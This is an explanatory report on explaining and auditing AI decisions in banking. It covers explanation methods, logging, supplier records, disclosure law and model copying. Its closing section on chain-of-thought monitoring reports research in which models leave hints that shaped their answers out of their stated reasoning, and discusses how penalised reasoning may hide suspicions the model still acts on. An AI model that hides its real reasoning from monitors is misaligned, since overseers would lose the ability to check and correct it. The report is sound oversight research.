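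Besides SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, they considered rule extraction, which fits one decision tree to imitate the whole model, and prototypes, which show similar past transactions. They gave each technique a mark from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combined the marks into a score for each audience:

- Regulators: 60 percent auditability, 40 percent traceability.
- Users (fraud analysts and customer service staff): 60 percent comprehensibility, 40 percent actionability.
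- Developers: 50 percent fidelity, 40 percent help with debugging, 10 percent efficiency.

Because the system blocks payments without asking a person, the regulators' scores were raised by 15 percent and the users' by 10 percent, up to a maximum of 5. The overall score weights the regulators' and users' scores at 40 percent each and the developers' at 20 percent.

| Technique | Regulators | Users | Developers | Overall | Overall per unit of cost | Assumed time |
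|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule extraction | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 7.8 | Offline only |
| SHAP | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 | 3.82 | 15.3 | Under 50 ms |
| Counterfactuals | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 11.5 | About 100 ms |
| LIME | 2.76 | 4.40 | 3.50 | 3.56 | 10.8 | About 80 ms |
| Prototypes | 2.30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.52 | 10.7 | About 60 ms |

Rule extraction has the highest overall score, and SHAP has the highest score per unit of cost. Mestre and colleagues recommend SHAP for every transaction, counterfactuals for blocked payments that a customer disputes or an analyst reviews, and weekly rule extraction for compliance files.

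Almost all of this rests on judgement. The bank is a "representative system profile", not a real deployment. The marks come from the literature and expert opinion, the weights are provisional, and the times are typical figures, not measurements from this system. Small changes in the marks also reorder the table. If counterfactuals got 4 for traceability instead of 3, they would score 3.99 overall and come top. SHAP leads on cost only because it got 4 for efficiency where counterfactuals got 3, and with equal marks the two would nearly tie. Mestre and colleagues are encouraged that an earlier study of staff turnover led to the same recommendation, but it used the same formulas and weights, so the agreement is weak support.

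The recommendation may still be sensible, but more because of timing. At its stated precision and recall, the model would flag about 3,900 payments a day, or one in 1,070. The bank needs counterfactuals for only a small share of these, and customers dispute a block after it has happened, so the bank can compute the counterfactuals outside the 200 ms.

### Dividing up the 200 milliseconds

Suppose the bank divides its time like this:

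| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Network and security checks | 30 ms |
| Fetching the card's history and computing the inputs | 90 ms |
| Running the model | 10 ms |
| Writing the record | 20 ms |
| Reserve for slow moments | 30 ms |
| Left for the explanation | 20 ms |

Whether 20 ms is enough depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) timed SHAP on models that detect attacks on connected devices from 39 inputs. XGBoost took 0.27 ms to predict a single case, and SHAP took 3.3 ms to explain it. For a random forest, which averages many large trees, prediction took 14 ms and explanation took 126 ms. The random forest raised the fewest false alarms, but a bank that needs live explanations within 20 ms could not use it.

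Models built on language models are far slower to explain. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that one such model answers in about 130 ms. A full SHAP explanation requires 1,028 evaluations, which took 13 to 54 seconds on the faster models and 290 seconds on the slowest.

On this budget, SHAP on XGBoost can stay in the live path. Given the assumed times, everything else in the fraud study's table has to move out of it, and so does any explanation of a language model by this method. If data retrieval slows from 90 to 120 ms on a busy day, even the XGBoost explanation has to leave the live path or use up the reserve. The software should then send the decision on time and queue the explanation, because a late answer may cause the payment to fail.

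A bank that can't wait for queued explanations can train a second model to predict the Shapley shares directly. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) used such approximators in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They need a single pass and can meet limits of a few milliseconds, but the bank then has to version and retrain the approximator as well. If it updates the fraud model without retraining the approximator, its explanations will describe a model it no longer uses.

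Explaining fewer cases also saves time, but how much depends on which cases need explanations. In the fraud example, explaining only flagged payments removes 99.9 percent of the work. Tolay wanted to explain attacks the model had missed, which are harder to select because they look like normal traffic. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and normal cases, covering about 90 percent of the missed attacks saved only 28 to 32 percent of the computation.

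### Writing the record before or after answering

The 20 ms for the record also involves a choice about whether to answer before the record is on disk. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured a prototype that signs a record of each decision. When the program answered while the record was still in memory, the median time was 0.14 ms. When it waited for the operating system to confirm that the record was on disk, the median was 16 ms, and the slowest one percent took 30 ms or more. But if the program answers early, a crash before the record reaches disk can leave a blocked payment with no record of why.

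Waiting for the disk also limited the prototype to about 240 records a second on one machine. Five million decisions a day average 58 a second, so a peak of just over four times the average would exceed that limit. The bank could instead wait for the disk only when it blocks a payment, which is rare, and accept that a crash may erase the records of the last few approvals.

### What to keep

The bank can store each explanation or recompute it on request. A stored explanation shows what the bank told the applicant, but not whether it was true. Recomputing it can check that, provided the bank can restore everything that went into it. Refusals and blocks need both. For approvals, the means to recompute are usually enough:

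- the inputs exactly as the model received them, with the source and time of each
- the versions of the model and of the code that prepares its inputs
- the estimate, with every limit and lending rule in force
- the explanation method, its version and settings, any random seed, and the baseline
- the reasons sent to the customer, and any override with the officer's name and grounds

Records need the exact input values because tiny changes can alter an explanation. Tolay made very small changes to some measurements that left the prediction the same and the model's confidence almost unchanged. With XGBoost, a typical pair of explanations shared only four of their five leading inputs. A bank that rounds incomes to save space could therefore get a different list of reasons when it recomputes the explanation for a refusal.

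The AI Act's logging article doesn't specify which fields credit models must log. Two standards are meant to fill this gap, but neither was final in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). One is CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging. According to the German engineering association VDE, it covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log and what the instructions for use should say about logs. It refers to the other, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, for help.

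Solozobov (2026) makes a more detailed proposal in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*. It groups the fields of a record under context, logic, links to other systems, quality, human overrides and time. Each record also contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so altering a record later breaks the chain. But Beshane points out that someone who controls the software, keys and logs can rewrite everything unless an outsider holds an earlier receipt.

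Solozobov recommends storing personal inputs as hashes, which are codes computed from the data that, for most kinds of data, can't practically be reversed. The bank can use a hash of the applicant's income to confirm that a given figure is the one it used, but it can't run the model on the hash. To recompute her explanation, it must keep the actual income somewhere with stricter access controls.

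Some facts become known only after a decision, such as whether a blocked payment was fraud. Solozobov would add them as new records linked to the original, and never edit the original. The system should record the model's inputs at the time of the decision. If a background job looks up an applicant's income an hour after the refusal, it may store a different figure from the one the model used.

### How much space the records take

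At 4 kilobytes a record, 5 million decisions a day produce 20 gigabytes of records a day, or 7.3 terabytes a year. Five years of records take up 36.5 terabytes before backups and search indexes are added, a modest amount for a bank.

Solozobov estimates, without data from a working system, that a minimal record takes 200 to 500 bytes, one with the inputs and abbreviated logic takes 2 to 5 kilobytes, and a full one takes 5 to 20 kilobytes. Minimal records would shrink the daily total to 2.5 gigabytes at most. But they leave out the inputs, so the bank could use them to prove that it made a decision, but not to help explain it. Solozobov advises keeping at least the middle-sized record for every decision a high-risk system makes.

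Copying the baseline into every record can waste far more space than recording each decision in detail. If the baseline consists of 50 past customers at 4 kilobytes each, the copies would add a terabyte a day. The bank should instead store each version of the baseline once and put its identifier in the record. Old models take little space by comparison. Tolay's XGBoost model was under a megabyte, so five years of weekly versions would fit in a quarter of a gigabyte.

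### The monitor, analyse, build, explain loop

Fraud detectors and loan models usually get their explanation software piece by piece. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposed a general arrangement called MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain), adapted from a loop that IBM designed for self-adjusting systems. The paper's example is a driver who must stop at roadworks although the lane ahead looks clear.

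| Component | What it does | For the driver | For the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects sensor data, commands, questions and earlier explanations | The car's lane and the traffic controller's response | The output of every component and the final decision |
| Analyse | Detects that someone needs an explanation, because they ask or because something unusual happens | The controller stops a car in the apparently clear lane | A refusal, or a question from an officer |
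| Build | Finds the causes and stores them in an internal format | A car is coming through, and an emergency vehicle is waiting | Short time in the job, its share and the recorded start date |
| Explain | Puts the result in a form that suits the reader | A sentence on the dashboard | A letter, or a detailed screen |
| Model learning | Updates the system's models of its own behaviour and of its readers | A new reason for stopping | A new lending rule |

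The build step is usually the hardest. It relies on an explanation model, which links events to their causes. Engineers can write one by hand as a tree, with a condition and a ready-made sentence at each branch. A tree is easy to add to an existing product, but it covers only the situations the engineers foresaw. Blumreiter and colleagues also describe executable scenarios, which are rules with attached reasons. If the driver asks why the emergency vehicle has priority, the program can search past states for the event that gave the vehicle priority. The same rules can run the traffic controller itself, so the explanation is unlikely to diverge from the behaviour. The bank's scoring model has no such rules, so its build step would have to use an attribution method.

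*From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) justifies separating "build" from "explain" on the grounds that different readers need different presentations. For the bank, this separation also means that the letter and the officer's screen draw on the same finding and can't name different causes. But the monitor has to cover the whole system. If it covers only the scoring model, the explanation will cite the applicant's job instead of the separate rule about debt payments described earlier.

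MAB-EX is more useful as a checklist than as a proven design. Beyer and colleagues describe it as still largely conceptual, with only a partial prototype. They reviewed 105 studies and found 24 that dealt with self-explaining systems by their definition, most of them also conceptual.

### When a supplier holds the evidence

Suppose the bank uses an outside service to read payslips, a credit bureau for payment history and a hosted scoring model. The payslip service misreads 3,200 euros as 2,300, and the bank refuses the loan. The bank's log shows 2,300 but not where the mistake arose. The bank owes the applicant an explanation, but the payslip service has the evidence of the misreading.

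Piernot's November 2026 analysis, *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, describes this arrangement as common. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, configuration or thresholds behind a particular result. Suppliers also update hosted models, so a system the bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

Part of the remedy belongs in the interface with suppliers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a compliance checklist for hiring systems, covers whether the logs record each call to an external AI component, the component's identifier or version, and the output it returned. The bank can require every response to include these details and reject any that doesn't. Solozobov's schema adds a link to the supplier's own record and a note of what the software does when a supplier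 fails. If the credit bureau doesn't answer in time and the program fills in an average payment history, the bank may refuse the applicant based on data about other people, and nobody will discover this unless the record marks the substitution.

The contract should cover the rest. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A payslip service that deletes its records after seven months would meet that minimum but leave the bank unable to answer a complaint in the eighth month. The contract should require the supplier to keep records for five years, as the bank does, and set a deadline for handing them over. It should also require notice before a model changes and specify who keeps the records if the supplier closes or the bank leaves. Before signing, the bank could pick ten decisions from a trial and ask the supplier to reconstruct them.

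### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that chooses its own steps and calls other software as tools. An agent that handles loan complaints might read the file, query the credit bureau, ask another company's agent to check an employer, and then draft a reply. An error in any of these steps could make the reply wrong.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, every tool call with its parameters and result, and the outcome. It also recommends keeping traces of the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced it. When several organisations' agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent. In practice, this means every agent passes on the same case number,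 and each record identifies the step that led to it.

Solozobov describes Faramesh, a system that authorises agents' actions and deliberately leaves their reasoning out of its records. It records the requested action, the policy version, a fingerprint of the system's state, and whether it permitted, deferred or denied the action. Those facts can be checked, whereas an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice. Investigators will still want the reasoning as a source of leads, so it makes sense to log it separately and not treat it as proof.

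An agent's decisions are also harder to replay than a scoring model's. The credit bureau's data will have changed, the language model may answer differently, and repeating a tool call could send a second letter. The log has to include the tool results so that an investigator can replay the case without making any calls. Thirty calls that return 10 kilobytes each add up to 300 kilobytes, 75 times the size of the loan record.

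Even a perfect replay may not settle a complaint. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that many logs hold enough data to repeat a decision but not to judge whether the process was appropriate. Judging the complaints agent's process would take a record of what it was allowed to do and when it should have called in a person. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly includes approvals in the trail, so an investigator can find out who changed a configuration and who approved the change.

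### Signs that the arrangement is failing

These faults rarely stop a system from making decisions, so the bank has to look for them:

- A recomputed explanation no longer matches the stored one. Someone may have changed the baseline, the input code or a software library.
- The stored model and inputs give a different estimate from the recorded one.
- The explanation component has an older version date than the model it explains.
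- The number of records differs from the number of decisions, or the sequence numbers have gaps.
- The queue of unexplained decisions grows, and letters go out before their explanations are ready.
- More records contain default values, or supplier responses without a version.
- Officers override the model more often, and give the same few words as grounds each time.

A nightly program could recompute 200 randomly chosen past decisions and report any that don't match their records. If 2 percent of the records were faulty, it would have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one on the first night. Solozobov concedes that the fields in the proposed schema would deteriorate like any other paperwork, so someone also has to be responsible for the report and have the authority to stop a release when it shows a fault.

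## Deciding what to disclose, and to whom

The bank must now decide who may see its model, its method for finding reasons and its records. The law requires it to disclose some of this information. But if it sent the applicant everything, she would struggle to find the reasons for its decision among the technical files, and a competitor of the software company could get those files from her.

### Different readers need different documents

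| Reader | Question | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Is this decision right, and what can I do about it? | The reasons in her case, the entries behind them and a way to object |
| Loan officer | Should I follow this estimate? | The main inputs, any missing data, and a warning if the case is unlike those the supplier tested |
| The bank's purchasing team | Will this product work for our customers? | Tested performance for each group of borrowers, known limits and plans for updates |
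| Supervisor or court | Did the bank follow the law? | The full records, access to the model and staff who can answer questions |
| The public | Does the system treat people acceptably overall? | Its purpose, and how often it refuses people or staff reverse it |

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a structured document that states a model's purpose, data, tested performance and limits. Model cards suit the purchasing team best. If a card states that a scoring model is less accurate for self-employed borrowers, a bank with many self-employed customers may buy a different one. But a loan officer has no time to read the card between applications.

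The public often learns more from figures on a system in use than from a card written before release, which can't contain them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives an example from WISeR, a US Medicare pilot in which AI systems help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and clinicians then reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, raising the total to 84 percent. The public got records from the pilot only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

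### The US label for predictive tools in health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. When HHS (2023) announced new transparency rules, it said that more than 96 percent of hospitals used certified software.

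Those rules, known as HTI-1, covered predictive tools inside the software, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool they supplied. According to Nonalgorithmic, these included who built and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, its performance and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. People in the industry called this set a model card or compared it to a nutrition label.

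The card did not have to appear on the alert itself. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that developers could display the plain-language description directly, put it behind a click or link to it. A developer could therefore comply by providing a link that a busy doctor would probably never follow.

ONC finalised the HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026. On 28 December 2026, the effective date given in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule ends the duty to provide the attributes and the duty to manage the tools' risks. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that federal certification will no longer check whether developers watch for a model's predictions getting worse over time.

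### The agency's reasons and its evidence

When ONC proposed the change in December 2025, it cited developers who said that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. The agency also said it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed any of them. It had seen no evidence that the cards led hospitals to remove a poor algorithm or test an algorithm on their own patients.

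ONC also withdrew its original forecast that the cards could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone because hospitals would choose better models. By late 2025, it had found no published research showing that hospitals chose or used AI better, and it concluded that the benefits were not appearing.

Its other arguments concerned cost and fairness between companies. Developers of certified software complained that they had to produce cards while other companies selling similar AI tools did not, and that the work held back innovation. The proposal also cited a January 2025 presidential order to review the previous administration's AI policies. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

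There is little evidence about how many people read the cards. The claim that clinicians lacked time came from an April 2025 letter by the developers' trade association, less than four months after the duty began, and developers had an interest in ending the duty. A lack of public evidence also doesn't establish how many people read the cards. ONC cited usage figures from large vendors for another function it wanted to stop certifying, including 66 million medications that users of Epic's software had reconciled between records, but it gave no such figure for the cards.

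Still, it is plausible that few clinicians read them. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to decide whether to examine the patient, and a description of the training data from other hospitals will seldom help.

### The objectors' reply

Most public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the card's real readers were the hospital teams responsible for procurement, governance and safety. These teams could read the card before buying a tool and later compare the developer's promises with the tool's performance. If so, counting clicks during care would miss much of the card's use.

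The California Department of Justice (2026) supported this view with an inquiry it began in 2022. Many hospitals told the department that they relied on vendors' assurances that the vendors' tools were ethical and unbiased, and that they generally had little insight into how vendors built their models. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but reported no internal check on whether this reduced bias.

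The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90 percent of the more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition later tried out its own model cards in 36 health systems.

This is good evidence that hospitals want information, but much weaker evidence that the federal cards gave them what they needed. The inquiry began before the cards existed, and people can call transparency important without having opened a card. The department accepted that some providers might struggle with the cards, but argued that the agency should improve the cards rather than drop them.

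Nonalgorithmic's strongest argument concerns the nondiscrimination rule that ONC is relying on. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or similar factors as inputs. The cards had to state whether a tool used specific demographic data. Hospitals will keep the duty but lose a standard source of the information they need to meet it. It adds that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so the FDA can't fill the whole gap.

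A large hospital group can write the 31 attributes into its purchase contracts, but a small rural hospital may not have the leverage. ONC accepted a similar argument elsewhere in the rule. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after most commenters objected, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). Small and rural providers had worried most because they had the least power to demand those features by contract. Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the rule, defends the different treatment by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security themselves. The hospitals in California's inquiry couldn't easily verify a vendor's training data either.

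### What the savings figure covers

HHS expects HTI-5 to save 108.1 million dollars a year from 2027. All the future savings together have a present value of 1.55 billion dollars, discounted at 7 percent a year. These estimates cover the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, revises seven others and reduces testing. Many of those changes have nothing to do with AI, so the total can't be used to estimate what the cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), the developers' trade body, welcomed several parts of the rule but did not single out the cards.

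A developer that has already built the cards can keep them and draw on the dispute to make them more useful. The alert could include one sentence that a nurse can act on, such as "not tested on patients under 18". The developer could send the full card to the hospital's AI committee before purchase and with each update. The developer could also record how often each group opens the card, which neither ONC nor its critics knew when they were arguing.

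### When people adapt to what they learn

Publishing more about a model can change the behaviour it measures. In the earlier example, a loan broker tells clients to close an unused credit card, which can make that input useless. But paying off debt can make the borrower safer to lend to.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 loan applicants have a favourable entry in their files. Of these 200, 4 percent default, compared with 10 percent of the other 800. The bank then publishes which entries it counts, and 400 of the 800 change theirs to the favourable one. The table compares an entry that only signals lower risk with one that causes it, such as paid-off debt. The second case assumes that applicants who pay off debt become as safe as the original 200.

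| | Before | After 400 people close an unused card | After 400 people pay off debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults among people with the favourable entry | 8 of 200 (4%) | 48 of 600 (8%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |
| Defaults among the others | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All defaults | 88 | 88 | 64 |

When people merely close a card, the gap in default rates between the two groups shrinks from six percentage points to two, so the bank learns much less from the input. The original 200 are also worse off, because a retrained model would put them in a group with an 8 percent default rate even though they are as safe as before. When people pay off debt, the gap stays the same and 24 fewer of them default.

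Colombia provides a measured example of harmful disclosure. Its government used a poverty score based on household interviews to decide who could receive welfare benefits. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that scores suddenly bunched just below the eligibility limit at about the time when local officials received the formula. The households had not become poorer, and the paper attributes the jump to corrupt manipulation of the scores. A designer therefore also has to consider who enters the data.

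Disclosure can also improve behaviour. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. Those who received messages telling them they could view their credit score were less likely to have overdue accounts, and had slightly higher scores a year later. Borrowers could see their score but not the formula behind it, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a lender published its whole model.

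The bank can therefore be open about debt and missed payments and more careful with inputs that people can change without becoming safer borrowers. It can't identify these inputs from correlation alone, since the unused card and the debt looked identical in the data before anyone reacted. It needs evidence about what happens when people change an input, for example from borrowers who paid off debt after a change in the law.

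A bank can disclose less about how it detects fraud. When it blocks a payment, the customer needs to know about the block and how to lift it. But if the bank also published the exact amount that triggers a check, thieves would keep their payments below it.

### Personal data in explanations

An explanation can reveal information about people other than its recipient. The risk is clearest when the explanation describes similar past customers, since "We refused a 43-year-old vet in your town who had the same debts" might identify someone. A counterfactual explanation carries the same risk if the program uses a real record as its example instead of constructing one.

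Numerical explanations can leak information too. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested whether an outsider could use them to find out whether a person's record was in a model's training data. Explanations based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each input, leaked a significant amount of this information. Methods that alter the inputs and observe the result leaked less in their tests, though they can be less faithful to the model. Being in the training data may itself be sensitive. If a lender trained a model only on people who had been through debt counselling, anyone who could confirm that a neighbour's record was in the training data would learn that the neighbour had received counselling.

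The risk depends heavily on how many explanations one person can get. An applicant who receives a single letter with four reasons learns very little about anyone else. A web page that returns exact shares for any invented applicant, as often as a visitor likes, reveals far more. The bank can limit the number of requests, round the figures and build its examples from artificial records, but rounding also makes the explanation less exact for the applicant.

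### Copying the model and losing trade secrets

A competitor may be able to reproduce a model by studying its answers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested this on commercial services that host models for customers. They made an exact copy of a decision tree trained on German credit data with 1,150 queries in under 11 minutes. The service returned predictions with confidence values but no explanations.

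In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), Milli, Schmidt and colleagues found that copying a model from gradient explanations took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying it from predictions. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the list of weights, so one complete explanation reveals everything except the constant.

These results apply to someone who can send a model many questions, which a refused applicant normally can't do. The main danger to the bank comes from an open testing page or a partner with unlimited access. A copy is worth less than the original because it lacks the training data and will go out of date as borrowers change. But the software company may still lose customers to a rival that uses a copy and never paid for the research.

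If the company publishes its code, it also permanently loses trade secret protection for that code. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if the information is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Much of what an applicant needs is unlikely to meet that definition. Every lender looks at income and missed payments, so naming these factors doesn't help competitors. The company's exact curves, the code that prepares its inputs and some of its data sources are more likely to qualify. If the company puts all of this in one document marked "confidential", the bank will have trouble disclosing the harmless parts.

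### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's Court of Justice considered how to weigh trade secrets against the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. The customer asked how the assessment worked, but Dun & Bradstreet declined to give more detail, citing trade secrets.

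The case concerned the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to produce a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand.

Handing over the algorithm or another complex formula does not meet this standard, nor does describing every step in detail. The court reasons from the purpose of the right, which is to let people state their view and contest the decision. If the bank sent the refused applicant all forty curves of an additive model, the disclosure would be complete, but she would still have to find her place on each curve and add up the results to see that her time in the job had decided the case.

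The court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which resembles a counterfactual explanation. Because the court's standard includes the word "actually", a letter about how the model treats borrowers in general, or a plausible reason written after the decision, would probably not meet it.

The court held that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court handling the case, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws from generally excluding access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

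### A separate layer for authorities and courts

To follow this procedure, the bank needs restricted evidence that an authority or court can examine when someone disputes its letter to the applicant. The letter should be adequate without disclosing any secrets, so that most applicants never have to argue about them.

For the refused loan, that layer would hold the records the bank already keeps to recompute the explanation. It should also let the authority's staff run the stored model on the applicant's record and on variations of that record. The bank should log every use because the layer contains personal data.

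The software has to be able to release part of a record without the rest. Each item could carry a label showing who may see it and, if the company claims a trade secret, what harm disclosure would do. Suppose an authority decides that the applicant may see the size of each factor's contribution but not the curves behind it. If the system stores the two separately, the bank can comply the same day. If they are only in one long technical report, someone has to redact it by hand and may leave in a secret or remove something the applicant is entitled to see.

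When evidence is in a restricted layer that only the authority sees, the applicant can't challenge it, and the authority needs staff who know what to look for. Putting as much as possible in the letter reduces both problems, and so does asking the software company to justify each claim of secrecy before the first dispute.

The software company may hold the code and refuse to share it even with the bank. The contract should therefore also require the company to deliver the disputed material directly to an authority or court by a fixed deadline, under that body's confidentiality rules. The bank can rehearse this before launch by having an outside lawyer play the authority and request the file for one test refusal.

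## Making the reasoning and internals of language models readable

The bank's complaints agent runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of parameters trained to predict text. Suppose the refused applicant writes, "I did not miss the March payment. Your branch posted it late." The agent reads her letter and her file and recommends rejecting the complaint. The complaints handler must decide whether to follow that recommendation, but the methods used to explain the scoring model are little help here.

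### Why methods for tables fail on text

An additive model can describe each input's effect with one curve because a column means the same thing in every row, but a word's meaning depends on the words around it. "Late" supports an applicant who writes "your branch posted it late" and counts against one who writes "I paid late", so no single curve could describe its effect. The model would need separate terms for combinations of words, and there are far too many combinations to fit or read.

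Attribution is similarly difficult for language models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) explains that software can calculate exact Shapley shares for boosted trees because each split tests only one input. Deep networks mix their inputs at every layer, so the software has to approximate the shares, which can take minutes for a language model.

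The shares would also be hard to interpret. The bank can measure the effect of an income by substituting other people's incomes, but the word "not" has no average value, and deleting it reverses the applicant's claim. Attribution also works by dividing a number, such as the 14 percent, whereas the agent produces a page of text.

Inspecting the network directly is no easier. Networks tend to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and Seet and colleagues consider it an expected result of training densely connected networks.

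Designers have tried to get models to write out their reasoning in words people can follow, or to build models with internal parts simple enough to trace.

### Why a model writes down its reasoning

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes to work through a problem before it answers. In transformers, the design behind nearly all leading models, this text also serves as working memory. A transformer produces each token, which is a word or part of a word, by passing its input through a stack of layers. Within that pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. To use a result from the top layer in the lower layers, the model has to write it as a token and read it back.

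Korbak, Balesni and colleagues make the case for reading a model's chain of thought in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They argue that if a task needs more consecutive steps than the model can do in one pass, the model must write some of its working in the text. People can usually understand that text because the model learned language from human writing.

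On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. Korbak and colleagues consider this habit a weaker protection because a change in training could remove it. The agent will probably have to write out some of its working if the complaint depends on six dates and a rule about bank holidays. But if the complaint depends on one obvious fact, the agent could decide within a single pass and then write a plausible argument for its decision.

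Anthropic tested how often models leave something that influenced their answer out of their stated reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. The complaints agent might similarly follow an officer's note in the file and cite only the payment record.

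A model needs very little reasoning to follow a hint, so the result mainly concerns whether it habitually writes its reasoning down. Korbak and colleagues criticize such tests in general because they mostly use simple questions and do not separate reasoning a model writes out of habit from reasoning it has to write to solve the problem. They accept that the written reasoning is incomplete and recommend reading it as one of several safety layers. But many of the bank's complaints are also simple, and the hint test is more relevant evidence for those.

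### Measuring whether the text is informative

A developer who wants to keep a model's chain of thought monitorable needs to notice when a design change makes it less so. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) offer a check that is easy to run. A language model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and on coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning someone would need to reach the answer). They grade only chains of thought that led to correct answers on hard problems, so that confused attempts don't lower the score.

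Five models from 2025 scored between 97.3 and 99.9 percent of the maximum for legibility and between 95.3 and 99.4 percent for coverage. The grader also responded correctly when the researchers damaged the texts, for example by encoding them or removing an important step. High scores don't establish faithfulness, though, because a text can contain a complete argument for an answer that the model reached in another way.

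OpenAI's evaluations of December 2025, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, test what a reader can work out from the text. A second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and answers a question about the first model's behaviour. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, describe three kinds of test:

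- **Intervention:** the researchers change some prompts, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must detect the change.
- **Process:** the monitor must identify the steps the model used to solve a problem.
- **Outcome property:** the monitor must predict something about the response, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The basic score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no negative cases.

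Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A company can therefore use a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a large one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but the total computing cost is higher. In a hypothetical case, a bank might pay 1.0 cent per complaint with the large model and 1.3 cents with the small one, or 30 percent more for reasoning its staff can check. The actual difference depends on the models and the task.

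### Whether to grade the reasoning in training

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. Developers can score only the answer or both the answer and the chain of thought.

Scoring a model's reasoning may make it less informative. Suppose the complaints agent writes, "This customer is probably lying," and the software company, embarrassed, penalises such sentences. The model may learn to stop being suspicious, or it may learn to leave the suspicion out of the text while still acting on it. In the second case, the handler would see a courteous analysis without the sentence that could have warned her.

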